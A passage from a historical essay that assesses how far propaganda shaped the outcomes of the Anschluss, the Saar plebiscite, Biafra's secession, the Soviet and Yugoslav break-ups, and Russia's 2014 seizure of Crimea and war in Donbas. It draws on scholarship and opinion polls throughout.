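Even so, Austrian support for the union was real. In unofficial votes in 1921, more than 98 percent of voters in Tyrol and Salzburg favoured joining Germany, though Germany was then a democracy and not Hitler's dictatorship. Austria's own Nazis won about 17 percent in Vienna's city election of 1932 and about 41 percent in a partial election in Innsbruck in 1933. Evan Bukey, in *Hitler's Austria* (2000), found that much of the population sincerely welcomed the union, and that many approved of the attacks on Jews that came with it. But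 Hitler's haste to stop Schuschnigg's plebiscite suggests that he expected to lose it, though Schuschnigg had set its terms in his own favour.

Gerhard Botz, who wrote a standard study of Vienna under the Nazis, described three overlapping takeovers of Austria in 1938: Austrian Nazis seized power in the streets, sympathetic officials took over the government, and the German army invaded. Years of Nazi agitation inside Austria plausibly contributed to the first two by supplying the crowds and officials who made resistance look hopeless. The crowds may also have affected the form the annexation took, since Hitler seems to have settled on full and immediate union only after his reception in Linz. Without the threat of invasion, however, Schuschnigg would have held his plebiscite.

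Ian Kershaw, a historian of public opinion in Nazi Germany, argued in *How Effective Was Nazi Propaganda?* (1983) that Nazi propaganda worked best where it could build on values and prejudices people already held, and poorly where it ran against them. This explanation fits both Austria and the Saar. The wish to undo the peace settlement of 1919 was one of the most widely shared views in the German-speaking world, so Nazi propaganda on this subject had a receptive audience.

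### What propaganda could add to a majority

Case studies are good at establishing the order of events, and sometimes that is enough. They show that the April 1938 campaign came too late to cause the Anschluss, and that the United States took the islands of 1898 without first holding a vote among their inhabitants. In Upper Silesia and the Saar, a vote came first and helped decide the outcome, but the order of events cannot separate the campaign's effect from those of the wars, murders and economic troubles of the same months. Rodriguez calls proving how audiences received propaganda "the bane of many a historian", and she has to infer it from censuses and election results. Economists have measured the effect of radio on the Nazi vote before 1933 by comparing places with strong and weak signals, but in the Saar the broadcasts, rallies, threats and sermons reached the same people at once.

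The best argument that propaganda mattered in the Saar is that it turned a likely majority for Germany into a landslide. About a third of voters had supported the left-wing parties in 1932, and those parties asked them to vote for League rule. With some Catholic opponents of Hitler added, League rule could conceivably have won 35 or 40 percent of the vote, but it won less than 9 percent. The Deutsche Front had driven the opposing campaign off the streets and made return to Germany look patriotic and inevitable.

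The margin of a plebiscite victory could affect whether a territory was divided. The Versailles Treaty allowed the League to divide the Saar according to the vote, and Upper Silesia had been divided after Germany won 60 percent of the vote there, with local majorities on each side. In the Saar in 1935, every voting district gave Germany at least 83 percent, so the vote gave no basis for division. The result also brought Hitler prestige and a useful precedent. Park (2025), in *Low Point*, notes that the Munich agreement of 1938, under which Germany took the Sudetenland, cited the Saar plebiscite.

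If the whole left-wing third had started out in favour of League rule, the 1935 campaign would have had to win over nearly three quarters of them. More likely, many were always going to vote for Germany, and others were afraid. Judging by the 1955 referendum, the Saar would probably have returned to Germany even without the campaign, though perhaps later or with a smaller majority. The campaign most plausibly affected the size of the victory and the use Hitler could make of it.

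## Historians on secession and the break-up of states, 1967 to 1999

Voters in the Saar chose a country that most of them already regarded as their own. Secessionists usually have a harder task, because they must win loyalty for a state that does not yet exist and then get other governments to accept it. Biafra, which tried to leave Nigeria in 1967, won wide sympathy abroad but never became an established state. Ukrainians voted for a renewed Soviet Union in March 1991 and for independence that December, and Ukraine became independent. In Yugoslavia, nationalist governments controlled television for years, but scholars still disagree about how many people its broadcasts persuaded.

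### Biafra: sympathy without a state

The leaders of Nigeria's Eastern Region declared the Republic of Biafra on 30 May 1967. The year before, rioters in northern Nigeria had killed tens of thousands of Igbo, the east's largest ethnic group, and more than a million refugees had fled to the region. Nigeria's army attacked in July 1967 and blockaded the territory until Biafra surrendered in January 1970. Heerten and Moses (2014), in *The Nigeria–Biafra war*, give estimates of one to three million deaths.

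Biafra's leaders turned to propaganda because they had little chance of winning on the battlefield. They first hired a Los Angeles firm, for a reported $400,000, and then a Geneva firm run by H. William Bernhardt, whose Markpress news service issued a bulletin almost every day. In *Biafra*, a reporter's account from the time, Meisler dismissed most of the bulletins as "exaggerated puffing".

The Biafran campaign's main claim was that Nigeria was committing genocide. For about a year it attracted little interest abroad. Then, in the summer of 1968, newspapers and television showed starving Biafran children, and the pictures reminded Western audiences of the Nazi camps. Supporters formed "Biafra committees" to raise money and lobby governments. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, later wrote that Biafran propaganda had gained "a degree of moral control over Western broadcasting systems".

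Wilson's government went on arming Nigeria anyway. Most of Nigeria's oil lay in Biafran territory, and Britain expected a united Nigeria to keep the oil flowing. Britain also feared losing influence to the Soviet Union, which was supplying Nigeria too. The United States followed Britain's lead but sent no arms. According to a 1969 document published by the U.S. State Department, a Biafran envoy dined with American officials and was still pressing for a meeting with Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. Most African governments faced separatists of their own and treated the war as Nigeria's internal affair, out of the same fear of precedent that Griffiths described in other secessions.

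Only five states recognised Biafra. Tanzania did so in April 1968, Gabon, Ivory Coast and Zambia in May, and Haiti in 1969. The first four acted before the Western press campaign took off and the photographs filled front pages. Tanzania cited humanitarian concerns, so the suffering itself may have influenced its decision.

The best evidence for the campaign's influence comes from France. President Charles de Gaulle wanted a weaker Nigeria next to France's former colonies, and small shipments of French arms for Biafra had reached Ivory Coast by January 1968. Deliveries grew after his government publicly backed Biafran self-determination that July, when public sympathy for Biafra was at its height. Public concern probably made it easier for him to do more of what he already wanted, but France never recognised Biafra.

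Three years later, Bangladesh also had wide international sympathy when it broke away from Pakistan, but it had the help of the Indian army too, which defeated the Pakistani forces there in about two weeks.

#### Did sympathy prolong the war?

In May 1968 Biafra lost Port Harcourt, its last access to the sea. Pérouse de Montclos (2009) argued in *Humanitarian Aid and the Biafra War* that the war was militarily over at that point and that foreign relief kept it going for another year and a half. Church agencies flew food by night from the Portuguese island of São Tomé to an airstrip at Uli, sometimes in planes that also carried weapons. The agencies agreed to enlarge the airstrip, on which Biafra's arms supply depended. They also paid for local food in hard currency, which Biafra's government could spend on arms.

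Estimates of this money vary widely. One from 1969 is that relief and mission organisations provided £4.3 million of Biafra's foreign exchange, nearly 60 percent of the total, and the French secret service provided £2 million. Another is that 15 percent of $250 million in humanitarian aid, or $37.5 million, was spent on military items. At the exchange rate of the time, that is more than twice the total foreign exchange in the first estimate. The first estimate may cover only part of the war, but the gap is too large for either figure to be strong evidence.

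Dan Jacobs, who disputed the charge against the relief agencies, pointed out that arms planes kept landing at Uli when the agencies suspended their flights. Pérouse de Montclos accepts that the Biafrans would have tried to fight on without aid. Heerten and Moses also give a lower estimate of the effect, writing that the military and humanitarian airlifts together delayed Biafra's fall by some months. Biafra's leader, Chukwuemeka Odumegwu Ojukwu, made the relief effort harder to separate from the war by refusing a relief corridor and daylight flights while people starved. Bello (2021) examines why he kept refusing them in *Ojukwu's Biafra*.

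Relief probably lengthened the war, though nobody can say by how much. Markpress is harder to blame, because missionaries inside Biafra had already alerted churches and aid organisations to the famine in the first half of 1968, and they would probably have done so without a public-relations firm.

Propaganda may have mattered more inside Biafra, where only about half of the 14 million inhabitants were Igbo. *Visual Propaganda and Biafran National Identity* (Wolff, 2025) describes how government artists used banknotes, stamps, posters and cartoons to build support for the war and a sense of nationhood. This may help explain why the new state held together for two and a half years under blockade, but the massacres of 1966 had already convinced many Igbo that they were safe only in the east. The propaganda linked that fear to a national identity, and it would have had much less to draw on without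 the killings.

### How nationalism spread through the Soviet Union

In *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State*, the political scientist Mark Beissinger set out to explain how the Soviet Union, a federation of fifteen republics, broke up so quickly. He writes that in 1987 almost every Western expert would have thought a break-up very unlikely. According to Governance Across Borders (2013), his data cover 6,663 demonstrations and 2,177 violent mass events between 1987 and 1992.

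In late 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, began a policy of openness, or glasnost, which loosened censorship and led the authorities to tolerate small protests. Few people campaigned for secession at first, even in the Baltic republics. The first huge protests came in February 1988, when up to a million Armenians demonstrated in Yerevan over Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region of Azerbaijan. That summer Baltic movements began to demand sovereignty, and the demand then spread to Georgia, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Moldova, Ukraine and eventually Russia, in what Liber (2003), reviewing the book, calls an "irrepressible momentum".

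*Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism* (Beissinger, 2009) gives two reasons why nationalist protest spread across the Soviet Union. Each successful protest showed people elsewhere that they could defy Moscow, and activists campaigned across borders. The Baltic movements shared pamphlets, expertise and tactics with other republics because they would be safer if Moscow faced many revolts at once. Demonstrations with nationalist but no democratic demands mobilised ten times more participants than those with democratic but no nationalist demands.

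Beissinger does not claim that nationalism alone destroyed the Soviet Union. He thinks Moscow could easily have crushed the Baltic movements if they had acted alone, and that repression could have stopped the challengers as late as early 1989. In April 1989, soldiers violently broke up a demonstration in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital. The backlash destroyed Communist control of Georgia and made many in the Soviet government doubt that the army could contain such revolts.

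Other scholars argue that the decisive events took place in Moscow's institutions, and that nationalism was mostly a consequence of the collapse. Central Asia gives them some support. In March 1991, officials in Kazakhstan reported that 94 percent of voters had backed a union of sovereign states, yet Kazakhstan was independent by the end of the year. It became a state without a strong independence movement because the union had dissolved. This is only weak evidence against Beissinger, who argues that revolts in other republics helped to dissolve the union.

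### Ukraine's two votes in 1991

On 17 March 1991 Gorbachev asked Soviet voters whether to preserve the union as "a renewed federation of equal sovereign republics". In Ukraine, 70.2 percent said yes. On 1 December, 90.3 percent voted for independence. Turnout was about 84 percent both times. About 22 million Ukrainians had voted for the union in March, and only about 9 million registered voters did not vote for independence in December, so at least 13 million people must have voted for the union and then for independence.

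Many of these people had changed their minds less than the two results suggest. The March ballot in Ukraine included a second question, on whether the republic should belong to a union on the basis of its own declaration of sovereignty, which claimed the right to a Ukrainian army, currency and borders. Since 80.2 percent voted yes, at least half of all voters must have said yes to both questions. Full independence was on the ballot only in three western regions, where about 85 percent supported it. The Helsinki Commission, a US government agency that sent observers, inferred from recent polls in *Referendum in the Soviet Union* (1991) that independence might already have won a majority across the republic.

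The rise to 90 percent still needs explaining. On 19 August hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup, which collapsed within three days. On 24 August Ukraine's parliament, where Communists held most of the seats, declared independence. Boris Yeltsin had just suspended the Communist Party in Russia, so a separate state offered Ukrainian officials a way to keep their positions. Grove, in *The Role of Ukraine's Communists in the Ukrainian Independence Movement*, notes that almost nobody had predicted the Communists' support for independence, but argues that it should not have been a surprise.

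The most important of these officials was Leonid Kravchuk, the parliament's chairman and the party's former head of ideology. He had begun to favour sovereignty in 1990 and won the presidency on the day of the independence vote. His main rival, the former political prisoner Vyacheslav Chornovil, joked that "my program is 30 years old and Kravchuk's is three months old". All the candidates urged people to vote for independence, so voters who wanted a familiar, cautious leader could now support both him and independence.

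#### How much did freer media matter?

In March, Ukrainian television refused airtime to Rukh, the main independence movement, while the Communist Party used the official media to campaign for the union. According to the Helsinki Commission's *The December 1, 1991 Referendum/Presidential Election in Ukraine* (1992), the republic's television and radio spent much of the autumn urging people to vote for independence. By then the warnings against independence came from Moscow's media, and many Ukrainians told observers that the warnings had only made them more determined.

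Ukrainians heard a wider range of arguments in December than in March, but their own state television was still partisan and had changed sides along with the politicians who controlled it. It backed the winning side both times, which could mean that it persuaded voters or that the stronger side controlled it.

Rukh's campaign may also have won votes. Between 10,000 and 20,000 activists, mostly from the west, travelled to the east and south with millions of leaflets. Independence won over 80 percent of the vote even in heavily Russian-speaking regions such as Donetsk, and 54 percent in Crimea. But the Helsinki Commission attributed non-Ukrainians' support partly to disgust with the Soviet Union, and thought local Russians knew that their neighbours might resent a vote against independence.

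Ukrainians could not have built an open independence movement without the freer media and freer protest that glasnost allowed over five years. Those freedoms explain much less of what changed in the nine months between the votes. Soviet authorities had been tightening censorship since December 1990, and the largest change in Ukrainian broadcasting came after the coup and after the republic's leaders switched to supporting independence. Nobody has made a comparison for Ukraine like the one economists made between East Germans with and without West German television.

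*The Double-Edged Sword of Ethnofederalism* (2008) gives another reason to stress leaders and events. It compares four periods in which Soviet strategy towards Ukraine differed, and rejects the common view that support for secession was rising unstoppably throughout 1991. If that is right, a different approach from Moscow might have kept Ukraine in some looser union.

The December vote led the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus to declare a week later that the Soviet Union no longer existed. Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, so the new state did not face the opposition that had defeated Biafra.

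### Television and the Yugoslav wars

Yugoslavia, a federation of six republics, broke apart in 1991 and 1992. Wars followed in Croatia and Bosnia, and later in Kosovo, a mainly Albanian province of Serbia, in 1998 and 1999. Mark Thompson's *Forging War* (1994) examined how governments in the region controlled newspapers and television and used them to prepare people for war. Many writers have treated this propaganda as a principal cause of the violence. Mueller (2000), in *The Banality of "Ethnic War"*, quotes a Belgrade journalist who told Americans that they too would have war in five years if every television station took its line from David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader.

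Mueller disagreed, arguing that after years of nationalist propaganda, the Yugoslav army largely fell apart early in the war because its soldiers deserted or refused to fight. Politicians and security services then recruited small bands of criminals and football hooligans, who did much of the killing. In a 1990 poll across Yugoslavia, 61 percent of people completely disagreed that each nation should have its own state, and 16 percent completely agreed. Election rules also exaggerated the nationalists' support. In Croatia, Franjo Tudjman's party won 69 percent of the seats with 42 percent of the vote, and in Serbia Slobodan Milošević's party won 78 percent with less than half.

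The poll is weaker evidence than it appears, because it averaged responses from very different republics. In Slovenia, about 88 percent of the whole electorate voted for independence that December. Mueller's figures are more useful on the narrower question of whether ordinary people wanted to fight their neighbours.

Gagnon (2004), in *The myth of ethnic war*, argues instead that the propaganda and violence were meant to silence opponents and keep their supporters at home, a strategy he calls demobilization. In the late 1980s Yugoslavia was close to major political and economic change, which threatened the people in power in Belgrade and Zagreb. Gagnon argues that they created violent conflict along ethnic lines to stop that change. Kakanien Revisited's *Bücher* (2005) quotes his claim that leaders turned to violence because they had failed to "play the ethnic card".

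In Serbia's election of December 1992, Milan Panić, a Serbian-American businessman, ran against Milošević and called for an immediate end to the war in Bosnia. *The Myth of Ethnic War* reports that Milošević responded by presenting himself as a moderate who believed in ethnic tolerance. This suggests he did not think most voters wanted a nationalist war. Official media called Panić a CIA agent, and more than 200,000 young Serbs who had refused to fight, and who would probably have supported him, had left the country. Panić still won about a third of the vote.

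Thompson could reasonably reply that a campaign does not need to convince most people if a few thousand armed men are enough to start a war. Broadcasts could attract some of those men and frighten everyone else into accepting their protection. Economists have also found that Serbian radio affected voting in the Croatian villages it reached. Thompson and Gagnon agree that leaders controlled the media to stay in power, and differ mainly over whether audiences came to hate their neighbours. The desertions and the flight of young Serbs support Gagnon on that point.

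Serbian leaders controlled television but still lost territory they wanted to keep. The Croatian army retook most of the Serb-held parts of Croatia in 1995. Kosovo's Albanians had boycotted Serbia's elections, and in 1999 NATO bombing forced Serbian troops out of the province.

### Why loyalties can seem to change overnight

A public change of loyalty can be much larger than the change in private opinion behind it. Ten people might all privately favour independence, but the first will say so whatever happens, the second only after one other person has, the third after two, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second person waits for two others instead, only the first speaks, although all ten hold the same opinion as before. Anything that reassured the second person, such as a leaflet, a failed coup or a party official changing sides, would then appear to have won nine supporters.

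This helps to explain why Soviet protests grew so fast once people saw others protest safely, and why Ukraine's eastern regions followed politicians they knew. Gagnon describes governments in Yugoslavia doing the reverse, making dissent dangerous, which let them treat silence as consent. It also partly explains why Biafra won more sympathy than recognition abroad. Western audiences gave up almost nothing by sympathising with starving children, whereas their governments would have lost influence or oil, or set a precedent they feared, by recognising Biafra.

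Beissinger would object that many people did change their minds. Polls recorded huge shifts in attitudes to the Soviet state, and in the Baltic republics independence went from a hope held by dissidents to something almost everyone supported. Polls cannot fully settle whether people changed their minds, because those who are afraid to demonstrate may also be afraid to answer honestly. Some Soviet citizens had probably long wanted independence and only now said so, while others had never considered it until it became possible. In either case, most people would not follow the campaigners until Moscow held back its army and local leaders changed sides.

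## Crimea and Donbas: surveys, soldiers and broadcasts

In 1991 Moscow did not use its army to stop Ukraine from leaving the Soviet Union. In 2014 it sent soldiers into Crimea and annexed the peninsula nineteen days after they seized its parliament, while Russian television backed the takeover. The same channels soon supported separatists in Donbas, the industrial region of eastern Ukraine made up of Donetsk and Luhansk provinces. A war followed there, and Russia gained control of only part of the territory. Pollsters worked in both regions before and after these events, so we know far more about what people wanted there than in the Saar or Upper Silesia.

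### Nineteen days in Crimea

The crisis began in Kyiv in November 2013, when President Viktor Yanukovych dropped an agreement with the European Union under Russian pressure. The protests that followed, known as the Euromaidan, drove him from power on 22 February 2014. The next day parliament voted to repeal a law that gave Russian official status in some regions. The acting president never signed the repeal, but the vote gave Russian broadcasters a real event to present as the start of persecution.

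On 26 February, supporters of Russia and of Ukraine clashed outside the Crimean parliament in Simferopol. Many of Ukraine's supporters were Crimean Tatars, a mostly Muslim people whom Stalin deported in 1944 and who now make up about 12 percent of Crimea's population. Early on 27 February, Russian soldiers without insignia took the parliament and government buildings. Deputies meeting under the soldiers' guard installed a new regional government led by Sergei Aksyonov, whose party had won about 4 percent of the vote in the previous regional election. They also called a May referendum on autonomy.

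Over the following days, troops took the airports and surrounded Ukrainian bases. On 6 March the deputies changed the question to joining Russia and brought the vote forward to 16 March. The official result was 96.77 percent in favour. President Vladimir Putin signed the treaty of annexation on 18 March.

In *Revisiting the 2014 Annexation of Crimea* (2017), the political scientist Gwendolyn Sasse argues that pro-Russian feeling in Crimea was latent and became a political movement only after the occupation. This slightly understates the earlier activity, because on 23 February a large crowd in Sevastopol, the home port of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, had already proclaimed a Russian citizen mayor. But Crimea's last serious separatist movement had faded by 1998, and nothing suggests that one crowd in a naval city could have taken the peninsula from Ukraine.

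### What Crimeans told pollsters before and after

Between 8 and 18 February 2014, while Yanukovych was still president, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) asked people across Ukraine what relations with Russia should be like. *How relations between Ukraine and Russia should look like*, from the Ilko Kucheriv Democratic Initiatives Foundation, reports that 41 percent of Crimeans wanted the two countries to unite into one state, up from 36 percent in 2013. The share was 33 percent in Donetsk, 24 percent in Luhansk and 12 percent in Ukraine as a whole.

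The KIIS survey is the best evidence of Crimeans' predispositions, but it has two weaknesses. Going by Crimea's population, probably fewer than 100 of the 2,032 people interviewed lived there, so the true figure for Crimea could have been ten points higher or lower. KIIS also asked whether Ukraine and Russia should unite, not whether Crimea should join Russia. Brookings' *Nuanced Views in Eastern Ukraine* reported that about 16 percent of people in Luhansk wanted the countries to unite that April, while Kyiv Post's *Almost 70% of citizens in south-eastern Ukraine against their regions joining Russia* reported that 30 percent wanted their own province to join Russia. If Crimeans made the same distinction in February, a majority may have been open to joining Russia before any soldiers appeared.

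Support was much higher in surveys after the annexation. In Pew Research Center's *Despite Concerns about Governance, Ukrainians Want to Remain One Country* (2014), based on interviews from April, 91 percent of Crimeans called the referendum free and fair and 88 percent wanted Kyiv to recognise the result. Only 54 percent said regions of Ukraine should be allowed to secede, so the wording of the question still made a large difference.

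In December 2014 the geographers John O'Loughlin and Gerard Toal commissioned the Levada Center, a Moscow polling firm, to interview 750 Crimeans. Their paper *The Crimean conundrum* (2015) reports that 84 percent of ethnic Russians and Ukrainians called the annexation absolutely the right decision, while about 20 percent of Tatars agreed. Of all respondents, 85 percent thought the peninsula was moving in the right direction, compared with 22 percent in a May 2013 poll by a different organisation.

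Support for joining Russia lasted in Crimea. In a survey of 2,000 people for Sasse's *Terra Incognita* (2017), 79 percent said they would vote as they had in 2014, and only 2 percent said they would not. A second Levada survey found 82 percent support in December 2019, compared with 86 percent five years earlier, according to Good Authority's *Six years and $20 billion in Russian investment later, Crimeans are happy* (2020).

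O'Loughlin and Toal believe support for joining Russia jumped after the revolution in Kyiv because television convinced ethnic Russians they would become second-class citizens. That is plausible, but no survey separates the effects of the broadcasts, the revolution and the language vote, or records opinion in the nine days before the soldiers arrived. Without the broadcasts, some Crimeans would still have heard about the language vote and disliked it.

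### Can answers given under occupation be trusted?

Dmytro Kuleba, then Ukraine's foreign minister, criticized the 2019 survey in an exchange that the Crimean Tatar Resource Center's *The Peril of Polling in Crimea* (2020) reprints. He argued that Crimeans risked prison for saying what they thought, that they had heard little but Russian propaganda for six years, and that many people had moved there from Russia while opponents of the annexation had fled. O'Loughlin, Toal and Kristin Bakke replied that they had used the same methods in other disputed post-Soviet territories and found similar gaps between local opinion and the parent state's view. Their reply does not address Kuleba's point about the fear of prison. Since May 2014, Russian law has made it a crime to call publicly for Crimea's return to Ukraine.

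Migration can explain only part of the result. *To Russia With Love* (O'Loughlin, Toal and Bakke, 2020) gives estimates that as many as 140,000 Ukrainians and Tatars had left and more than 250,000 Russians had arrived. Crimea, including Sevastopol, had about 2.35 million people. Even if every newcomer supported the annexation and everyone who left opposed it, support among the pre-2014 population would fall from 82 percent to about 75 percent.

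Fear of answering honestly could matter more. In 2019, 85 percent of Crimeans told interviewers directly that they trusted Putin. An experimental question designed to get honest answers on sensitive subjects put his approval at 55 percent. Trust and approval are different, so the 30-point gap is only a rough guide to how many people hid their views. Subtracting 30 points from support for joining Russia would leave 52 percent, and correcting for migration as well would leave somewhat less than half.

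In that worst case, Crimean opinion would be about the same as in February 2014, so the broadcasts would have persuaded few people on balance. If the answers were honest, support may have doubled, but the surveys cannot show how much of the increase came before the soldiers arrived.

Some answers suggest that respondents did not simply repeat Moscow's account, in which Crimeans themselves rose up and chose Russia. Only 25 percent of Sasse's non-Tatar respondents said that Crimea became Russian because of local mobilisation, while 33 percent chose Kyiv's long neglect of the region as the reason. Respondents also reported little trust in the new local authorities. But criticising local officials is safer than questioning whether Crimea should be Russian, and 18 percent of Tatars refused to say how they would vote in a new referendum. Sasse writes that nobody can determine how far such answers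 reflect real beliefs, though she is certain that a majority supported joining Russia.

The referendum is weaker evidence of public opinion than the surveys. According to an article published by the Foreign Policy Association, unofficial turnout estimates suggest that less than a third of Crimea's population may have voted to join Russia. Even if so, many people who did not vote may have approved of joining.

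### The dispute over "hybrid war"

Writers who consider information warfare decisive often describe the events of 2014 as "hybrid war", a loose term for combining military force with deception, sabotage and disinformation. General Breedlove's "blitzkrieg" remark helped to popularise this view. Darczewska argues for it more fully, citing the Russian campaign's scale and length, its emotional appeals and its simple messages about hatred of Russians, and describing the websites, discussion groups and diaspora organisations that spread them. Her case study relies on secondary sources and is much stronger on the campaign's methods than on its effects.

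In the American monograph *Russia's Social Media War in Ukraine*, Sinclair argues that bots, trolls and pro-Russian users helped Moscow take territory in the east by confusing Ukrainian forces and foreign governments, which gave pro-Russian fighters room to operate. This is a claim about deception rather than persuasion. Sinclair also treats the campaign as a test of the "Gerasimov doctrine", a supposed plan for modern war attributed to the chief of Russia's general staff, Valery Gerasimov. Mark Galeotti, a historian of Russia's security services, coined the phrase in 2014 and apologised for it in 2018. He explained that no such doctrine existed and that Gerasimov had been describing how he thought Western governments brought down regimes.

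Kofman and colleagues called the Crimean operation "a decisive and competent use of military force". They also warned that it would be hard to repeat elsewhere because the political, historical, geographical and military circumstances had been highly favourable to Russia. Russia already had a large naval base and thousands of troops on the peninsula, and Ukraine's government was only days old.

Leaked Russian documents offer another reason to doubt that information warfare was decisive. Maschmeyer (2021), in *Digital Disinformation*, describes a 2013 plan to keep Ukraine from signing the European agreement, neutralise the pro-European movement and bring the country into Russia's customs union by 2015. Moscow would place propaganda through personal agreements with the owners of Ukrainian television channels, and the plan did not mention digital media. Yanukovych did abandon the agreement,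 but his decision set off the protests that removed him. Leaked emails and calls indicate that the takeover of Crimea and the campaign in Donbas were contingency plans, and that Russia turned to force after its influence over the whole country had failed.

Online operations in Crimea seem to have been small. Maschmeyer found firm evidence of only one coordinated effort, in which Russian military intelligence used a handful of fake accounts. The only other firm evidence was of a few isolated deceptions, such as false text messages about a water cut. Television reached far more people. In a 2014 Gallup survey, Crimeans' four most popular news sources were all Russian channels.

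These broadcasts were necessary for the seizure only if someone would have stopped it otherwise. The people most able to do so were Ukraine's soldiers in Crimea, who stayed in their bases while Kyiv held back from ordering them to fight. Without years of Russian television, more civilians might have protested, as the Tatars did on 26 February, and the occupation might have been bloodier or more expensive. The broadcasts therefore plausibly helped make the occupation easy, but it is much harder to see how civilians would have driven out thousands of troops.

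### Donbas: similar broadcasts, fewer soldiers

On 6 April 2014, pro-Russian crowds seized government buildings in Donetsk, Luhansk and Kharkiv. Police retook the building in Kharkiv within two days. On 12 April Igor Girkin, a former Russian security officer, led about fifty armed men in seizing the town of Sloviansk in Donetsk province. The separatists held their own referendums on 11 May and announced huge majorities, but over the summer the Ukrainian army recovered much of the territory. In late August Russian army units crossed the border and defeated the Ukrainian army at Ilovaisk. The separatists kept about a third of Donbas.

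KIIS polled the eight south-eastern provinces in April 2014, with at least 400 interviews in each. In Donetsk, 27.5 percent wanted their province to join Russia and 52.2 percent did not. Kyiv Post's *More than 75 percent of southeast residents oppose armed seizure of buildings* (2014) reports that 18 percent in Donetsk and 22 percent in Luhansk supported the armed men taking over offices.

| Province | Wanted Ukraine and Russia to unite, February 2014 | Wanted own province to join Russia, April 2014 | Armed help from Russia in 2014 | Control at the end of 2014 |
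|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea | 41% | Already annexed | Thousands of soldiers from February | Russia |
| Donetsk | 33% | 28% | Irregular fighters from April, army units from August | Divided |
| Luhansk | 24% | 30% | Irregular fighters from spring, army units from August | Divided |
| Odesa | 24% | Under 16% | Little | Ukraine |
| Kharkiv | 15% | 16% | Little | Ukraine |

Luhansk and Odesa started with the same share of people in favour of uniting with Russia. Luhansk, unlike Odesa, has a long border with Russia, across which men and weapons could move. In Odesa, street fighting and a fire on 2 May killed 48 people, most of them pro-Russian activists, and the local pro-Russian movement collapsed. Girkin later told a Russian newspaper that without his unit the uprising would have fizzled out in Donbas too, as it had in Kharkiv and Odesa. He had an interest in exaggerating his own importance,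 but the sequence of events supports his claim.

The comparison is imperfect because Crimeans were already more favourable to Russia and audiences did not all receive the same programmes. In March 2014 the new authorities in Crimea replaced Ukrainian channels with Russian ones, while Kyiv ordered cable companies elsewhere to drop the main Russian channels. People near the border could still receive the Russian channels with an aerial. Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas used differences in reception to show that Russian television raised the pro-Russian vote in Ukraine's elections later that year.

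People who accepted a Russian message did not necessarily want to join Russia. In April, 63 percent of people in Donetsk agreed with Moscow's central claim about the annexation, that Crimeans had freely chosen Russia. Fewer than half as many wanted their own province to join Russia. By September, after months of fighting, 16 percent of people in Donbas wanted to join Russia, 26 percent wanted an independent state, and 42 percent preferred more autonomy inside Ukraine, according to Ilko Kucheriv Democratic Initiatives Foundation's *Majority of Donbas population wants to live in Ukraine* (2014).

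The political scientist Elise Giuliano attributes much of the support for separatism in Donbas to local grievances, including a sense that Kyiv had abandoned the region. Television could still have fed those grievances. As in Yugoslavia, a campaign could also matter by winning over a minority. In Donetsk, 18 percent supported the armed seizures. Nobody knows what the share would have been without Russian broadcasts, but if it had been 9 percent, Girkin would have found fewer recruits and more people willing to report him to the police.

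Jesse Driscoll and Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld suggest another way opinion may have affected the border. They mapped social media posts by Russian speakers in Ukraine that Russian analysts could have seen at the time. They concluded that the border moved only as far as the Russian army could go without occupying a hostile population, which meant Crimea and no further. On this view, Moscow could use public opinion to choose its targets without having to change that opinion. The argument is a conjecture, since they do not show that anyone in the Kremlin consulted such data, and Maschmeyer notes that only about 5 percent of Ukrainians used Twitter.

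### Who agreed with Russian messages in the rest of Ukraine

The war in Donbas and the campaign to turn other Ukrainians against the West both continued for eight years. In *Donetsk don't tell* (2025), Maschmeyer, Abrahams and colleagues tested how well that campaign worked through television and social media. They took 15 narratives that Ukrainian media monitors had linked to Russia. Eleven attacked the West rather than praising Russia. One, for example, claimed that the International Monetary Fund had enslaved Ukraine for its natural resources. Before the full invasion of 2022, KIIS asked a random sample of 903 people in unoccupied Ukraine which of 36 media sources they used, which of the narratives they had heard and believed, and what foreign policy they wanted.

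Regular viewers of three television channels belonging to Viktor Medvedchuk, an oligarch close to Putin, were more likely than similar people to agree with 14 of the 15 narratives. People who followed partisan channels on Telegram, a messaging app, or on YouTube were more likely to have heard 11 of the narratives, but more likely to agree with only one. The five anonymous Telegram channels had about 428,000 subscribers between them, less than 1 percent of Ukraine's population, and only about 18 percent of the messages the researchers coded contained any of the narratives.

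Regular viewers of Medvedchuk's channels were only 13 percent more likely to want closer relations with Russia. If that means 13 percentage points and watching caused the whole difference, the channels would have added fewer than three points to national support for closer ties, because only about a fifth of respondents watched regularly.

Even that small effect may be an overestimate, because the study is correlational and people choose what to watch. The channels may have persuaded some viewers, but they also attracted people who already distrusted the West. Between 11 and 38 percent of people had heard a given narrative before the survey, while between 25 and 56 percent agreed with it, and for every narrative more people agreed than had heard it. Many people therefore found the messages plausible the first time an interviewer read them out.

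Maschmeyer and colleagues reply that self-selection should have produced the same pattern on social media, and it did not. This is only a partial answer, because just 114 respondents followed the partisan social media channels. The survey's list of YouTube channels also ranged from the pro-Russian blogger Anatoliy Shariy to the pro-Western commentator Vitaliy Portnikov. If the researchers counted followers of both as one partisan audience, their opposite leanings could have cancelled out. Bufano, in *Donetsk May Tell*, also objects that the researchers did not account for people's earlier political views. The researchers did control for province and ethnic identity, which would capture some but not all of those views.

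Ukraine kept its pro-Western course through years of this campaign, and Maschmeyer and colleagues consider the 2022 invasion a sign that Russia had failed to change that course by other means. Ukraine might still have moved towards the West faster without the broadcasts. Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory also worked against its message, because it gave Ukrainians good reason to distrust Russia.

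### Approval that followed the annexation

In Russia, the largest measured change in opinion came after the seizure of Crimea. *A bottomless pit* (2014), a report by the Warsaw research institute OSW, put support for Putin at 85 to 86 percent, almost 25 points higher than at the start of the year. His ratings had been falling since he returned to the presidency in 2012, but after the annexation they stayed above 80 percent for about four years. Most of the rise came after the operation had begun, so it cannot have caused the operation, although Putin may have expected the annexation to be popular.

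Many observers credit state propaganda with the increase, but the political analyst Kirill Rogov asked how it could have succeeded when the government had been losing support for years. Rogov's *Crimean Syndrome* (2015) argues that the war brought poorly informed citizens back into political life and gave the regime an excuse to repress its opponents. In this account, television needed a dramatic event to reach people who usually ignored politics.

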